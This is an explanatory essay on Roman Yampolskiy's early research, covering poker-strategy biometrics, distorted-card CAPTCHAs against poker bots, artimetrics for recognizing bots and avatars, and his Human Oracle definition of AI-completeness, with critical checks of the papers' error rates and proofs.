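# Roman Yampolskiy's early research: behavioral biometrics, bot detection and AI-completeness

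## The doctoral work at Buffalo: recognizing poker players by how they play

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, best known today for arguing that people cannot control a superintelligent AI. His early research was on how a computer can tell who, or what, is at the other end of a connection. He began this work as a doctoral student at the University at Buffalo under Venu Govindaraju, a biometrics researcher who co-authored much of it. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists his 2008 dissertation as *Intrusion Detection using Spatial Information and Behavioral Biometrics*.

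A biometric is a measurable trait that a security system can use to check identity. Fingerprints and irises are physical biometrics. A behavioral biometric is a measurable pattern in what a person does, such as typing rhythm or betting style. Verification checks whether a user is who they claim to be. Identification determines which of many known users someone is, and it is harder because each added user is another chance of a mix-up. A biometric system can mistakenly let an impostor in (a false accept) or turn a legitimate user away (a false reject). Intrusion detection is the automated search for break-ins, and the behavior-based kind looks for activity that does not fit the account's owner.

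A bot is a program that acts in a game or online service in place of a person. Two tests for telling machines from people also recur in Yampolskiy's work. The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's. A CAPTCHA is an automated test that websites use to keep bots out, because people pass it easily and current programs fail it.

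### The poker story

In *When good chatbots go bad* (2012), the journalist Peter Nowak described how Yampolskiy came to the subject of bots. As a doctoral student, Yampolskiy played chess and poker online because opponents of his own level were hard to find nearby. He noticed that some of his poker opponents were online at all hours, clicked a button in exactly the same spot every time, or ignored chat requests. After what Nowak calls "some simple monitoring", Yampolskiy concluded that at least half the players in a typical game were bots. He also objected to people running several bots at one table and having them share their private cards, which left a human player facing a team.

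A journalist published this recollection four years after the doctorate. It includes no count of tables, site name or explanation of how Yampolskiy confirmed that a suspect was a program. He reposted the piece on his blog, so he presumably thought it fair, but "at least half" is best read as a player's estimate.

He had given LiveScience a different answer in *Scientist Catches Criminals Online* (2009), when asked what drew him to his field. He said he had always wanted to understand the people around him, had concentrated in psychology as an undergraduate, and saw behavioral biometrics as a way to combine that interest with computing. He named Turing as his greatest influence, for wartime codebreaking rather than the Turing test. Both accounts can be true, since Nowak was explaining an interest in detecting bots and the interview was about the choice of behavioral biometrics. The papers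 also fit that reading, since the early poker work was meant to catch a human thief using someone else's account, and bots came in afterwards.

### From logged hands to a profile

The fullest early description of the system is in Yampolskiy's *Human Computer Interaction Based Intrusion Detection*, a 2007 conference paper that is half survey and half experiment. Yampolskiy cites work from 2002 that had identified Go players by features such as their opening moves, and a study that had inferred chess players' strategies from their games. He added the idea of using strategy as a credential that an online casino could check while the customer played.

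The game was Texas Hold'em. As Yampolskiy and Govindaraju explain in *Game Playing Tactic as a Behavioral Biometric for Human Identification*, each player gets two private cards, and a first round of betting follows (the "pre-flop" stage). The dealer then reveals three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each of these stages. In each round, a player can fold (give up the hand), check (pass without betting), call (match a bet) or raise (increase the bet).

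The software builds its profile from a database of past hands or from a live game. For each stage it computes how often the player takes each action. The paper prints the result for a player named Bob:

| Stage | Hands | Folded | Checked | Called | Raised | Check-raised | Re-raised | All-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-flop | 224 | 67% | 7% | 21% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Flop | 68 | 28% | 54% | 32% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 3% |
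| Turn | 46 | 24% | 52% | 28% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| River | 33 | 18% | 52% | 33% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 39% |

A poker player can quickly see from this table that Bob folds two thirds of his hands before the flop, seldom raises, and mostly checks or calls when he stays in. The percentages for the later stages add up to more than 100%, presumably because a player can check and then call within one round. The column of hand counts shows how far to trust the percentages and is not part of the profile. That leaves seven actions at four stages, or 28 cells, although the paper counts 24 dimensions. Dropping one action would give 24, but Yampolskiy does not explain the difference.

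To check whether Bob is really at the table, the system builds a second profile from recent play and measures how far it lies from the stored one. The 2007 version used Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions:

d = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … ]

where each x is a percentage in the stored profile and each y is the matching percentage in the new one. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the software alerts the network's administrator. Otherwise it goes on collecting hands.

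In an invented example, Bob's pre-flop row is 67, 7, 21, 4, 0, 0, 1, and a thief who takes over his account plays a looser, more aggressive game, with the row 45, 5, 30, 15, 0, 4, 1. The differences are 22, 2, 9, 11, 0, 4 and 0. Their squares add up to 706, and the square root is about 26.6. If the gap is equally large at all four stages, the total distance is √(4 × 706), or about 53. This is below the paper's threshold of 75, so the thief gets through, assuming that the entries are percentage points (the paper doesn't specify the units). Yet the thief's play is a substantial change from Bob's. Before the flop, the thief stays in with 55% of hands against Bob's 33% and raises nearly four times as often.

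Lowering the threshold could cause Bob to be rejected as himself, because his own profile varies. If he played another 224 hands in exactly the same style, the cards would differ and so would his percentages. Chance alone would typically put the two profiles about 34 points apart, according to a rough calculation that treats hands as independent draws. Roughly half of the squared distance comes from the river, where seven percentages are based on 33 hands. Plain Euclidean distance gives these river figures the same weight as the much more reliable pre-flop ones.

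### The experiment

Yampolskiy tested the method on 30 stored profiles. He compared each one with another profile from the same player and with one from a different player chosen at random, for a total of 60 comparisons. At the threshold of 75, the system made 8 false accepts and 5 false rejects. The other 47 decisions were right, an accuracy of 78.33%.

The paper gives the false accept rate as 13.33% and the false reject rate as 8.33%. Both figures come from dividing by all 60 comparisons. The usual practice is to divide false accepts by the number of impostor attempts and false rejects by the number of genuine ones, since an impostor cannot be falsely rejected. There were 30 of each. On that basis the system accepted 26.7% of impostors and rejected 16.7% of legitimate players, about double the printed rates. The accuracy figure is unaffected. (The paper also reports that the algorithm "positively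 verified" 28 users, which is hard to square with the rest: 30 genuine comparisons less 5 false rejects leaves 25.)

Guessing would have scored 50% in this design, so the profiles do carry information about who is playing, but how much is less certain. With only 60 comparisons, the margin of error around the 78% score is roughly 66% to 87%. The paper also describes no separate group of players for choosing the threshold, so the result may slightly overstate how well the method works.

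The even split between thieves and honest players also matters for Yampolskiy's intended use. In a hypothetical case where a casino checks 10,000 sessions and 10 involve a stolen account, the system would catch about seven of the thieves at the recomputed error rates, but also flag some 1,665 honest customers. An administrator could not act on such alerts alone, though they might be useful as one signal among several. Yampolskiy did say that the right threshold depends on which errors an operator can tolerate.

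His survey of the field in the same paper lists verification accuracies of 94.7% to 100% for keystroke dynamics (the timing of a person's typing), 98.25% to 100% for mouse dynamics, and 53.0% to 78.33% for game strategy, where the top figure comes from the poker experiment itself. The studies had different users and set-ups, so small differences between the figures mean little, but the gap between game strategy and the other two is large. A plausible reason is that typing and mouse movement depend on muscle habits and produce many measurements in a few minutes, while a poker player makes only a handful of choices per hand, many of them forced by the cards.

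Strategy offered convenience in exchange. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju point out that their method needs no special hardware and no noticeable enrollment period, that it keeps checking throughout the session, and that it recognizes the user rather than the machine or the location. Poker servers already record every action, and a thief with the right password would still have to play like the victim.

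### What the dissertation added

Yampolskiy then looked for a better way to compare profiles. *Similarity Measure Functions for Strategy-Based Biometrics* (2008) compared a measure built on expert knowledge of poker data with general-purpose measures and found that the tailored one worked better. The general-purpose measures included Euclidean distance and Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each difference by how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. *Dissimilarity functions for behavior-based biometrics* tested two tailored functions, and one of them beat the standard alternatives. One would expect this from Bob's table, because a measure that accounts for a river percentage being noisier than a pre-flop one, or for some actions revealing more about a player than others, has an advantage over one that treats all cells alike.

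Another improvement was to record the circumstances of each action. Poker players commonly bet differently depending on where they sit and how many opponents are left, so a profile that averages over these differences will shift whenever the table changes, even if the player does not. *Generation of artificial biometric data enhanced with contextual information* (2008) proposed adding spatial, temporal and contextual information, and reported that this makes the baseline profile more stable. The word "spatial" in the dissertation's title may partly reflect Yampolskiy's funding. He held a four-year National Science Foundation fellowship, according to SPIE, the optics society that published several of these papers, and his 2007 affiliation links the fellowship to geographic information systems.

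Such detailed records were slow and expensive to collect, so the same paper described a way to generate and validate synthetic poker profiles. Synthetic data is useful for testing software but is weaker evidence about people, because a generator can only reproduce the regularities its designers knew to include.

Yampolskiy's own experiments on imitation produced the most awkward finding for the whole approach. In the 2007 survey he had judged behavioral systems fairly hard to get around because an attacker needs intimate knowledge of someone else's habits, but he added that faking those habits might be "very straightforward" once an attacker had that knowledge. A year later, *Mimicry attack on strategy-based behavioral biometric* (Yampolskiy 2008) reported experiments in spoofing a strategy-based system. *Behavioural Biometrics*, a January 2010 briefing from ENISA, the European Union's network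 security agency, describes the outcome in general terms, saying that a program can learn to play like a chosen target. ENISA took that passage from Yampolskiy's paper and thanked him for his advice, so the briefing is not independent confirmation.

Still, the result is easy to believe, because a poker player's style, unlike a password, is visible to everyone at the table. Yampolskiy had noticed a related privacy problem, which was that an opponent who obtained a stored profile could study it for weaknesses and use them to win money. He recommended encrypting the profiles, which protects the casino's copy but doesn't stop opponents from learning a player's style by watching. ENISA passes on the suggestion of adding a CAPTCHA, since a program that can copy a person's betting may still fail a test that people find easy. The dissertation proposed a CAPTCHA for poker and also extended profiling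 from human players to bots.

The dissertation is less clear about whether its subject was verification or identification. Yampolskiy set out to find the impostor among all registered players, which is identification, but conceded that behavioral biometrics are not distinctive enough to do this reliably. The 2007 paper likewise says that game strategies suffice only for verification, "unless the set of users is extremely small". In 2008, Yampolskiy and Govindaraju published a survey and classification of behavioral biometrics, which ENISA recommended for its summary of error rates. Because of such error rates, the agency concluded that many of these methods were useful only alongside something stronger, such as a fingerprint reader.

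### Behavioral biometrics since then

Later work has overtaken the 2007 view of identification, at least for board games. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on millions of online chess games. The network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, and the average over a player's games is that player's profile. Given 100 games by an unknown player and 100 by each candidate, it picked the right person among thousands with 98% accuracy. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that an improved version of the same method reached 98.5% accuracy in Go, among 200 players with 100 games each. With only five games each, accuracy dropped to 46.5%.

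The method still follows the outline of the Buffalo system, which reduces play to a vector, stores it, and measures how close new play comes to it. Yampolskiy chose his percentages by hand and tailored a distance function to them, whereas McIlroy-Young and colleagues had the network learn its own features, with a training objective that pulls games by one player together and pushes different players apart. They also used far more data. Their results don't show that poker players would be as easy to identify, since chess has no hidden cards and many chess players repeat the same openings, which helps identify them. But the general claim that strategy is too uniform to single a person out looks wrong.

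Commercial and academic interest has moved toward continuous authentication, which checks a user throughout a session and not only at login. The poker system in Yampolskiy and Govindaraju (2009), *Strategy-based behavioural biometrics*, already did this by continuously comparing a player's current actions with the stored signature. Most current systems, however, rely on movement and device signals rather than strategy. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) cites a study of 59 Android users that combined touch, movement and power consumption and reached an equal error rate of 6.1% to 6.9%. The equal error rate is the value at which false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent. For the poker experiment, it would lie between 16.7% and 26.7%.

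Researchers still use games to test behavioral biometrics. In *BEACON*, Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people playing the shooter *Valorant* for about 102 hours, collecting some 90 million mouse events and roughly half a million keystrokes. They then tested whether neural networks could tell which of the 28 was playing. By comparison, Bob's profile was based on 224 hands. The number of people studied has grown much less than the volume of data, and many of the public datasets that Singh and colleagues list have fewer than 100 subjects.

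Change over time also remains a problem. In 2007, Yampolskiy rated the permanence of these biometrics as low because people learn and find faster ways of doing things. Researchers were still measuring the effect in the autumn of 2026. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) follows stored typing profiles over eight weeks, and *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) tries to model the drift directly.

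## Keeping bots out and telling them apart: card tests and artimetrics

A bot's programmer could easily correct the habits that gave poker bots away to Yampolskiy. *Embedded Noninteractive Continuous Bot Detection* (Yampolskiy and Govindaraju, 2008) lists the checks that online casinos were known to use: scanning a player's computer for known bot software, timing the player's reactions, and looking for sessions of more than 12 hours without a break. A bot could get around these checks by running under a random name, playing for a few hours at a time and varying its actions. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju therefore looked for a way to stop bots from playing well instead.

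### The card as the test

Their solution was to turn the playing cards into CAPTCHAs. Instead of a clean picture of the king of hearts, the player sees a distorted one, much like the warped letters on a website's login page. A person can read it and carry on, while a bot that misreads it will bet on false information. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju break an ordinary CAPTCHA into six steps and their embedded test into four ("player" here means a human or a bot):

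| Ordinary CAPTCHA | Embedded test |
|---|---|
| 1. The computer generates a test | 1. The computer generates a test whose solution is the card it has dealt |
| 2. The player sees the test | 2. The player sees the test |
| 3. The player tries to solve it | 3. The player tries to solve it |
| 4. The player submits an answer | 4. The player bets according to what they read |
| 5. The computer marks the answer | |
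| 6. The computer reports the result and allows or blocks access | |

The casino can distort the shared cards as well as the private ones, so the flop, turn and river each bring new tests. A person who misreads a card can look again. Players don't submit answers, so a bot gets no error message that could help its author improve it. The bot also loses money while it fails, which Yampolskiy and Govindaraju expected to discourage further attempts.

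One drawback is that the casino doesn't learn the result either. Despite the word "detection" in the paper's title, the test only handicaps a bot and gives the operator no direct evidence for closing an account. The bot, meanwhile, can get some clues about whether it has misread the cards. If it reads two cards in the same hand as the king of hearts, at least one reading is wrong. When a hand ends in a showdown, it can also check its readings against who wins the pot, since the pot goes to the player with the best cards.

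Golle and Ducheneaut, at the Palo Alto Research Center, had already proposed building CAPTCHAs into games in *Preventing Bots from Playing Online Games* (2005). For example, a character in a role-playing game might need a hunting license, which the player would get by naming the animal in a picture. The player would be solving an image CAPTCHA without leaving the story.

Golle and Ducheneaut thought this approach suited slow games with rich graphics and loose rules. For poker and chess, they favored a tamper-proof device resembling a small calculator. The player would type in a number shown on its screen, and the device would then display a code to send to the game server. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju found a place in a card game where a CAPTCHA could fit without interrupting play.

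### What the trial measured

Yampolskiy and Govindaraju tested the cards on five volunteers, all enthusiastic online poker players. After 15 minutes of practice, the volunteers could read 99% of the cards correctly in about a second. The remaining 1% were the most distorted and took a second or two longer. The volunteers also said they noticed the distortion less over time.

This is decent evidence that keen players will tolerate such cards, although five people is a very small sample and the paper doesn't say how many cards they read. The paper reports no trial against a bot, so it doesn't show that the cards stop bots. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju relied on the fact that a casino could use any well-developed CAPTCHA distortion, which would make the cards as resistant to bots as that CAPTCHA.

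A text CAPTCHA usually shows a string of several characters, and much of the difficulty for a program is working out where one ends and the next begins. But a card has only 52 possible values, and two symbols are enough to show its rank and suit. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju cite a 2005 paper by Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues whose title states that computers beat humans at recognizing single characters in text-based tests.

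The test also depends on the picture being the only source of information about the cards. *Bot, Cyborg and Automated Turing Test* (Yan, 2009) describes a student's CAPTCHA in which the server sent the answer as plain text to the player's computer, which then drew the distorted image. A bot could read the answer from the network traffic. A casino that sent the names of the cards to its customers' software, or wrote them to a log file during the hand, would have the same problem however well it distorted the pictures.

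### The person behind the bot

Yampolskiy and Govindaraju call their test "outsourcing-proof", where outsourcing means that a bot forwards the test to a paid human helper. They argue that nobody could safely buy the helper's answers, because the game never shows whether an answer was right and so the buyer can't check it.

Jeff Yan, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, had made the opposing case about CAPTCHAs in general at a 2006 workshop, before the card test appeared. He argued that a CAPTCHA can establish at most that there is a human somewhere behind the computer, and that a cheat can arrange for one. Yan calls the combination of a person and a bot a "cyborg", in which the bot does the tedious or difficult work and the person steps in for the tests. The person could be the cheat, a friend, or a worker in a low-wage country.

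This seems right for the card test too. A bot's owner could check a helper's work by mixing in cards whose values are already known, or by sending the same card to two helpers and comparing their answers. Employers often check only a sample of the work they pay for.

Whether this would pay depends on the cost, for which Yan gives a simple formula:

C = f × t × c

where C is the total cost to the cheat, f is the number of tests per unit of time, t is how long the testing goes on, and c is the average cost of solving one test. Ordinary CAPTCHAs are weak in games because f has to be small, or the interruptions would ruin the fun. The card test does much better on this count, since every card is a test and the players have to look at their cards anyway.

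But c is very small. Suppose a table deals 60 hands an hour and a bot stays in for a third of them, seeing all five shared cards each time. It has to read 120 private cards and 100 shared ones. If a helper needs three seconds to read and type each card, that is 11 minutes of work per hour, so one helper could serve about five tables. These numbers are invented, except for the reading speed, which roughly follows the trial. On these numbers, the card test would probably make bots more expensive to run but not impractical, at least at tables where the stakes exceed the helper's wages.

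Golle and Ducheneaut distinguish "human presence", which means that a person must contribute something for the game to go on, from "human play", which means that every action comes from a person. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju adopt both terms and concede that human play is probably unrealistic. They don't much object to people using a bot as an adviser, which they compare to an extra feature that can make a game more interesting if everyone has access to it. Their target was the independent bot, which could continue almost as before if a person were hired to read the cards for it. Requiring human presence still has some value because, as Golle and Ducheneaut point out, there would presumably be far fewer poker bots if each needed a person to attend it.

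Yan considers ways to make sure that the *right* human is present, including checking the typing rhythm of the person who answers the CAPTCHA. That check can't be used with the card test, which removed the typed answer.

### The chess version

Four years later, *Development of Embedded CAPTCHA Elements for Bot Prevention in Fischer Random Chess* (McDaniel and Yampolskiy, 2012) applied the idea to a board game. Many chess bots work by "screen scraping", comparing the images on the board with stored pictures of the pieces. McDaniel and Yampolskiy's software rotates each piece by a random angle of up to 35 degrees in either direction and lowers its resolution.

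In ordinary chess this would achieve little, because every game starts from the same position and a bot can track every piece by following the moves. Fischer Random chess shuffles the back row before each game, within certain rules (for example, the king must stand between the rooks), so a bot has to recognize the pieces at least once.

Eleven players tried the program. On average, they rated the difficulty of recognizing the pieces at 6.5 out of 10 and needed 3.75 moves to get used to them. The second figure is less precise than it looks because the feedback form offered only three ranges: fewer than 3 moves, 4 to 7, and more than 8. The form's instructions also let players choose their own level of distortion, so the ratings do not all refer to the same test.

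McDaniel and Yampolskiy took the high difficulty rating as a sign that bots would struggle too. They did not test the program against a bot, and the inference is shaky because a rating from people is not evidence of how machines would do.

They acknowledged other weaknesses. If the program has only one set of piece images, a bot can compare each distorted piece with the originals and pick the closest match, a method they thought "could be fairly accurate". A bot could also work out what a piece is from how it moves. A human helping the bot is an even bigger problem in chess than in poker, because a cheat can type the starting position into a chess program in a few seconds and then enter the moves one by one.

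### The prediction and what became of it

The 2008 paper ends by warning that its method, like every defense that relies on the limits of current technology, would fail one day, when machines would perform "at a level that is indistinguishable from their human counterparts". Golle and Ducheneaut had similarly written in 2005 that nothing guaranteed the gap between human and computer abilities would last.

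The Avatar CAPTCHA asked users to tell photographs of human faces from computer-generated faces. Korayem, Mohamed and colleagues (2012), including Yampolskiy, found that fairly simple image-recognition techniques did very well and sometimes outperformed people. *Solving Avatar Captchas Automatically* (2012) likewise reports that a bot could pass as often as humans, but attributes this mainly to biases in the sets of pictures. The program may have picked up on incidental differences between the two sets without learning much about faces.

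Yampolskiy and Govindaraju's prediction has come true for simple reading and picture tests. The general-purpose AI models of 2026 can read distorted text and name the objects in a photograph, which is what most CAPTCHAs of 2008 required. A bot's owner no longer needs a helper or a specially written program to read the cards, so c in Yan's formula falls close to zero. A casino could distort its cards more heavily, but its customers would probably give up trying to read them while the software still could.

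### From poker players to poker bots

Yan's own approach to the cyborg problem was to look at players' behavior. Yan and colleagues had built a statistical model of aiming accuracy in shooting games that accounted for factors such as the distance to the target and whether the player was moving. In early experiments, it detected every player who used aiming software and flagged no honest players.

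In *Behavioral biometrics for recognition and verification of game bots*, Yampolskiy and Govindaraju (2007) proposed that a record of folds and raises might help to recognize a program as well as a person. They expected that, as programs came closer to people in ability, people would need to confirm a program's identity as they do a person's. They reported that their experiments showed both verification and identification of bots to be feasible. In *Behavioral biometrics for verification and recognition of malicious software agents*, they made the same case for security work, out of concern that someone might use such programs to undermine homeland security.

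"Feasible" is a modest claim, and it seems plausible because a bot with a fixed strategy doesn't get tired or angry and can play thousands of hands, so its averages should be more stable than Bob's. But two people who buy the same poker bot will have nearly the same profile, so the method would identify the product and not the person running it. That is enough to ban a known bot but not to find its owner. A bot's author can also change its strategy overnight.

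Yampolskiy came to call this field artimetrics, the use of biometrics on artificial entities such as robots, avatars and software agents. Marina Gavrilova, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, became his main partner in promoting it. Gavrilova and Yampolskiy's *State-of-the-Art in Robot Authentication* (2010) introduced a special issue of *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* on the subject, which also covered how robots can recognize people.

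### Avatar faces

An avatar is the figure that represents a user in a virtual world such as Second Life. People investigating crimes in these worlds wanted to track avatars by their faces, and the obvious first step was to try software made for human faces. *Evaluation of face recognition algorithms on avatar face datasets* (2011) reports scores from 53.57% to 79.9%, depending on the system, and describes the task as an open problem.

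*Face recognition in the virtual world* (2012) reports much better results. In one experiment, a commercial face recognition program reached 99.58% accuracy on avatars generated from photographs of 725 people. Another experiment used a purpose-built method to compare avatars from Second Life with one another. With the threshold set to accept 1% of impostors, the method accepted 96.33% of genuine matches when a person marked the position of the eyes and 86.5% when the software located them.

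The 99.58% figure is less useful to an investigator than it looks, because those avatars were made from photographs and so resembled the people in them. A user who designs a face from scratch need not make it look like their own. The Second Life figures are closer to the practical problem, but a suspect can still replace an avatar's face in a way that no one can replace their physical face.

### The writing style of chatbots

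Stylometry is the study of measurable features of writing, such as word choice. Scholars and police have long used it to work out who wrote a disputed text. In *Evaluation of authorship attribution software on a Chat bot corpus*, Ali, Hindi and Yampolskiy (2011) applied it to chatbots. They collected logs of chatbots talking to people and to each other, and concluded from initial experiments that identifying a bot by its style was feasible.

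In a follow-up, *Linguistic profiling and behavioral drift in chat bots*, Nawaf Ali, Derek Schaeffer and Yampolskiy examined whether that style stays the same. They presented the paper at a conference in Cincinnati in April 2012. According to Nowak, they charted the style of 11 well-known chatbots, using several years of transcripts from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which chatbots try to pass as human. They searched the transcripts for particular words and patterns. Several bots proved recognizable, especially Alice and Jabberwacky.

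Some of the others changed from year to year, as their programmers improved them or as the bots learned from new conversations. According to the study's abstract, any change in style made identification harder. But Yampolskiy told Nowak he thought researchers could keep up with a bot that changed gradually over several years by updating its profile. If someone replaced all of its code at once, he said, it would be "a completely different bot" and researchers could do little.

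Updating a profile is easy for Loebner contestants because each transcript is labeled with the bot's name. It is much harder for a criminal's chatbot, because the investigator needs new text known to come from that bot, and the profile was meant to establish where text came from in the first place.

The University of Louisville's online repository marks the study as withdrawn and gives no reason, though *Proceedings of the 23rd Midwest Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science Conference 2012* (Visa, Inoue and Ralescu, 2012) still lists it. A withdrawal can have a harmless cause, such as a copyright problem, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the findings. Nowak gives no error rates to help judge them.

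Drift is a bigger obstacle with today's chatbots. The chatbots in the Loebner transcripts changed when a programmer rewrote them or as they accumulated conversations. Current chatbots run on large language models, which will change their style within a single conversation if a user asks. Researchers who try to detect machine-written text have found that a carefully worded prompt can make their detectors less accurate. Their methods resemble those of the chatbot studies, but their work didn't necessarily grow out of artimetrics, since the stylometry of human authors is older than both.

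### What the 2012 article proposed

Yampolskiy and Gavrilova set out the program most fully in *Artimetrics* (2012). They argue that society was starting to rely on military robots, museum guides, office assistants and virtual-world avatars, and would need an automatic, reliable way to tell them apart. They wanted it to work without a central authority.

The article is mostly a survey and a research plan. The work already done covered game bots, avatar faces and chatbots. Yampolskiy and Gavrilova had also begun to build two datasets, one of avatar faces from two virtual worlds and one of text from chatbots that had done well in the Loebner contest. No labeled public datasets of this kind existed at the time, which made it hard for other researchers to compare methods. Beyond this work, Yampolskiy and Gavrilova suggested that one might recognize a search engine by its results, translation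 software by its linguistic quirks, a computer virus by its behavior, and perhaps one day a humanoid robot by its walk.

They acknowledged that a robot can already prove its identity with a digital signature, a cryptographic code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. But they preferred a humanlike method because it would help robots fit in among people. This is a weak reason when a robot's owner is willing to cooperate, because a secret key is much harder to fake than a face or a way of writing. The case for artimetrics is stronger when the owner wants to hide what the program is, as with poker bots and fraudsters' chatbots. But those owners also have the strongest motive to keep changing how their programs behave.

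## AI-completeness: the attempt to define problems that need human-level intelligence

The card test and the chatbot profiles both relied on machines behaving differently from people. Turing's 1950 test applies the same idea to conversation, which can reveal a speaker's knowledge, skills, preferences and strategies. In 2008, Yampolskiy and Govindaraju called the test "the ultimate multimodal behavioral biometric" (a multimodal biometric combines several kinds of evidence). This stretches the word "biometric" a little, because a biometric normally identifies an individual, while the Turing test only distinguishes people from machines.

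They also pointed out that CAPTCHAs always rest on problems that AI has not yet solved, so CAPTCHA designers would like to know which problems will remain unsolved longest. Around 2012, Yampolskiy took up a broader version of that question and tried to define the problems that a machine needs human-level intelligence to solve.

### NP-completeness and its informal cousin

His model was NP-completeness, a concept from the theory of how the work of solving a problem grows with the size of the input. Theorists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a fast algorithm can check. For example, checking that a given route through 50 cities is shorter than 2,000 miles is easy, even if finding such a route is hard. A reduction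 is a fast conversion of one problem into another, so that a solver for the second also solves the first. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of them. Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the theory of NP-completeness showed thousands of seemingly unrelated problems in physics, biology and industry to be the same problem in this respect.

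AI researchers had long used "AI-complete" as a loose analogy. Fanya Montalvo is usually credited with coining the term in the 1980s. The 1991 Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, applied it to problems that require human-level intelligence to solve, and gave vision and natural language as examples. Every attempt to solve these two problems had been hindered by the amount of background knowledge they seemed to need, even though both look self-contained.

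### Three earlier definitions

In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) wanted to justify these tests the way cryptographers justify encryption, by showing that breaking a code would mean solving a problem that experts believe is hard. They defined an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f), where S is a set of problem instances, D gives the probability of each instance, and f gives the right answers. Some fraction of people must be able to answer correctly with a probability above a chosen level, δ. The problem counts as hard if no current program reaches that level within a time limit, τ, and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find.

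Yampolskiy later remarked that this settles hardness by a vote of the AI community. But von Ahn and colleagues had good reason to rely on expert opinion, because if the brain is a kind of machine, it already runs a program that passes the test, and nobody can prove that programmers will never write another. They also warned readers not to inspect the definition "with a philosophical eye", since they only needed it to cover some AI problems.

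In 2007, Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir described a "human-assisted Turing machine", an idealized computer that can pass questions to a human. They measured a problem by how much work it requires from each. Šekrst explains in *AI-Completeness* (2020) that a conversation of n sentences takes the human and the machine about n steps each if the human remembers what came before. If the machine has to resend the whole conversation every time, it transmits 1 + 2 + … + n sentences, so its work grows like n². The human's work also grows like n² if the human has to reread everything. Other versions of the model allow for people who are slow, who are right only some of the time, or who do better when paid.

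In *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*, Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010) separated problems that require human-level intelligence from those of no interest to researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. They called a problem "AGI-hard" if it is at least as hard as any in the first group.

### The Human Oracle

Yampolskiy built on all three in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, written for the same April 2012 conference as the study of drifting chatbots. In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of a certain kind. Yampolskiy's Human Oracle takes in a string of symbols and returns what human minds would answer. One version, "HumanBest", is a union of all human minds, so it can do whatever any person can do. The other, "HumanAverage", gives the average decision of all minds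 or, where an average makes little sense, some other combination of their answers.

A computer is allowed to convert the input for the people inside the oracle, for instance by playing a string of bits as a video. It must not help them in any other way, because a person with a computer can solve more problems than a person without one.

The definitions follow those for NP:

| Term | Meaning | Example in the 2012 paper |
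|---|---|---|
| AI problem | The Human Oracle can solve it | Any of the AI-complete problems below |
| AI-complete | It is an AI problem, and every AI problem reduces to it | Turing test, question answering, speech understanding |
| AI-hard | Some AI-complete problem reduces to it | Programming |
| AI-easy | It reduces to some AI problem | None given |

"Easy" here means "no harder than", so the labels overlap. Every AI problem is AI-easy, including the Turing test, because it reduces to itself.

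In *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness*, Yampolskiy (2013) added "C-complete" problems, which concern consciousness. The oracle for these problems takes an input and produces no output, only a new internal state. It is hard to see how reductions would work, since a reduction uses the oracle's output.

### The proof and the reductions

To prove that the Turing test is AI-complete, Yampolskiy had to show that the Human Oracle can pass it and that every AI problem reduces to it. The first follows almost directly from the definitions, since the test requires humanlike performance and the oracle supplies it. The second holds because every AI problem has an input string and an output string, so one can give the test-taker the input as a question and expect the output as the reply. Copying out a question is fast, so the conversion takes polynomial time.

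Having shown that the Turing test is AI-complete, he could show that other problems are too by reducing the test to them. For question answering, he turned each of the judge's remarks into a question for a question-answering system and used its answers as replies. This works only if questions can refer back to earlier ones. Without that condition, he thought, existing machines could handle the problem, and he pointed to IBM's Watson, which had done very well against human champions of the *Jeopardy!* quiz show.

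For speech understanding, Yampolskiy used text-to-speech software to read the written questions aloud, so that a system that understands speech can answer them. The reduction works only if "understanding" includes answering, since a dictation program that transcribed every word correctly would return only the question. He therefore proved only that answering spoken questions is AI-complete. Photographing a page of questions would give much the same result for vision.

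Yampolskiy defined programming as turning a description in ordinary language into software that meets all the stated and unstated requirements. For example, a student asked to write a tic-tac-toe program knows without being told that the program shouldn't take an hour over each move. The Turing test can be reduced to programming by assigning someone to write a program that replies to the judge's remark as an average human would. He called programming AI-hard rather than AI-complete because people can't complete some assignments. His example was "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which nobody was known to be able to do.

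Chess fails his criterion because a position on a standard board can encode only a limited amount of information, too little for the questions a judge might ask. This result is sensible, since chess programs already beat every human player but could do nothing else. In a 2007 mailing-list exchange, Joe Shipman had guessed that if any existing game with formal rules was AI-complete, it was Go. Go should also fail Yampolskiy's criterion, since its board is finite too.

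### A gap in the proof

A reduction from one problem to another has to guarantee that any solver for the second also solves the first, and the reduction to the Turing test doesn't. Suppose the problem is to translate a passage of Sumerian. A few specialists can do this, so HumanBest can too, and it is an AI problem. As in the proof, a judge asks a machine to translate the passage during a Turing test. The machine replies that it has no idea how, as nearly everyone would. The judge has no reason to think it isn't human, so the machine passes the test without translating anything.

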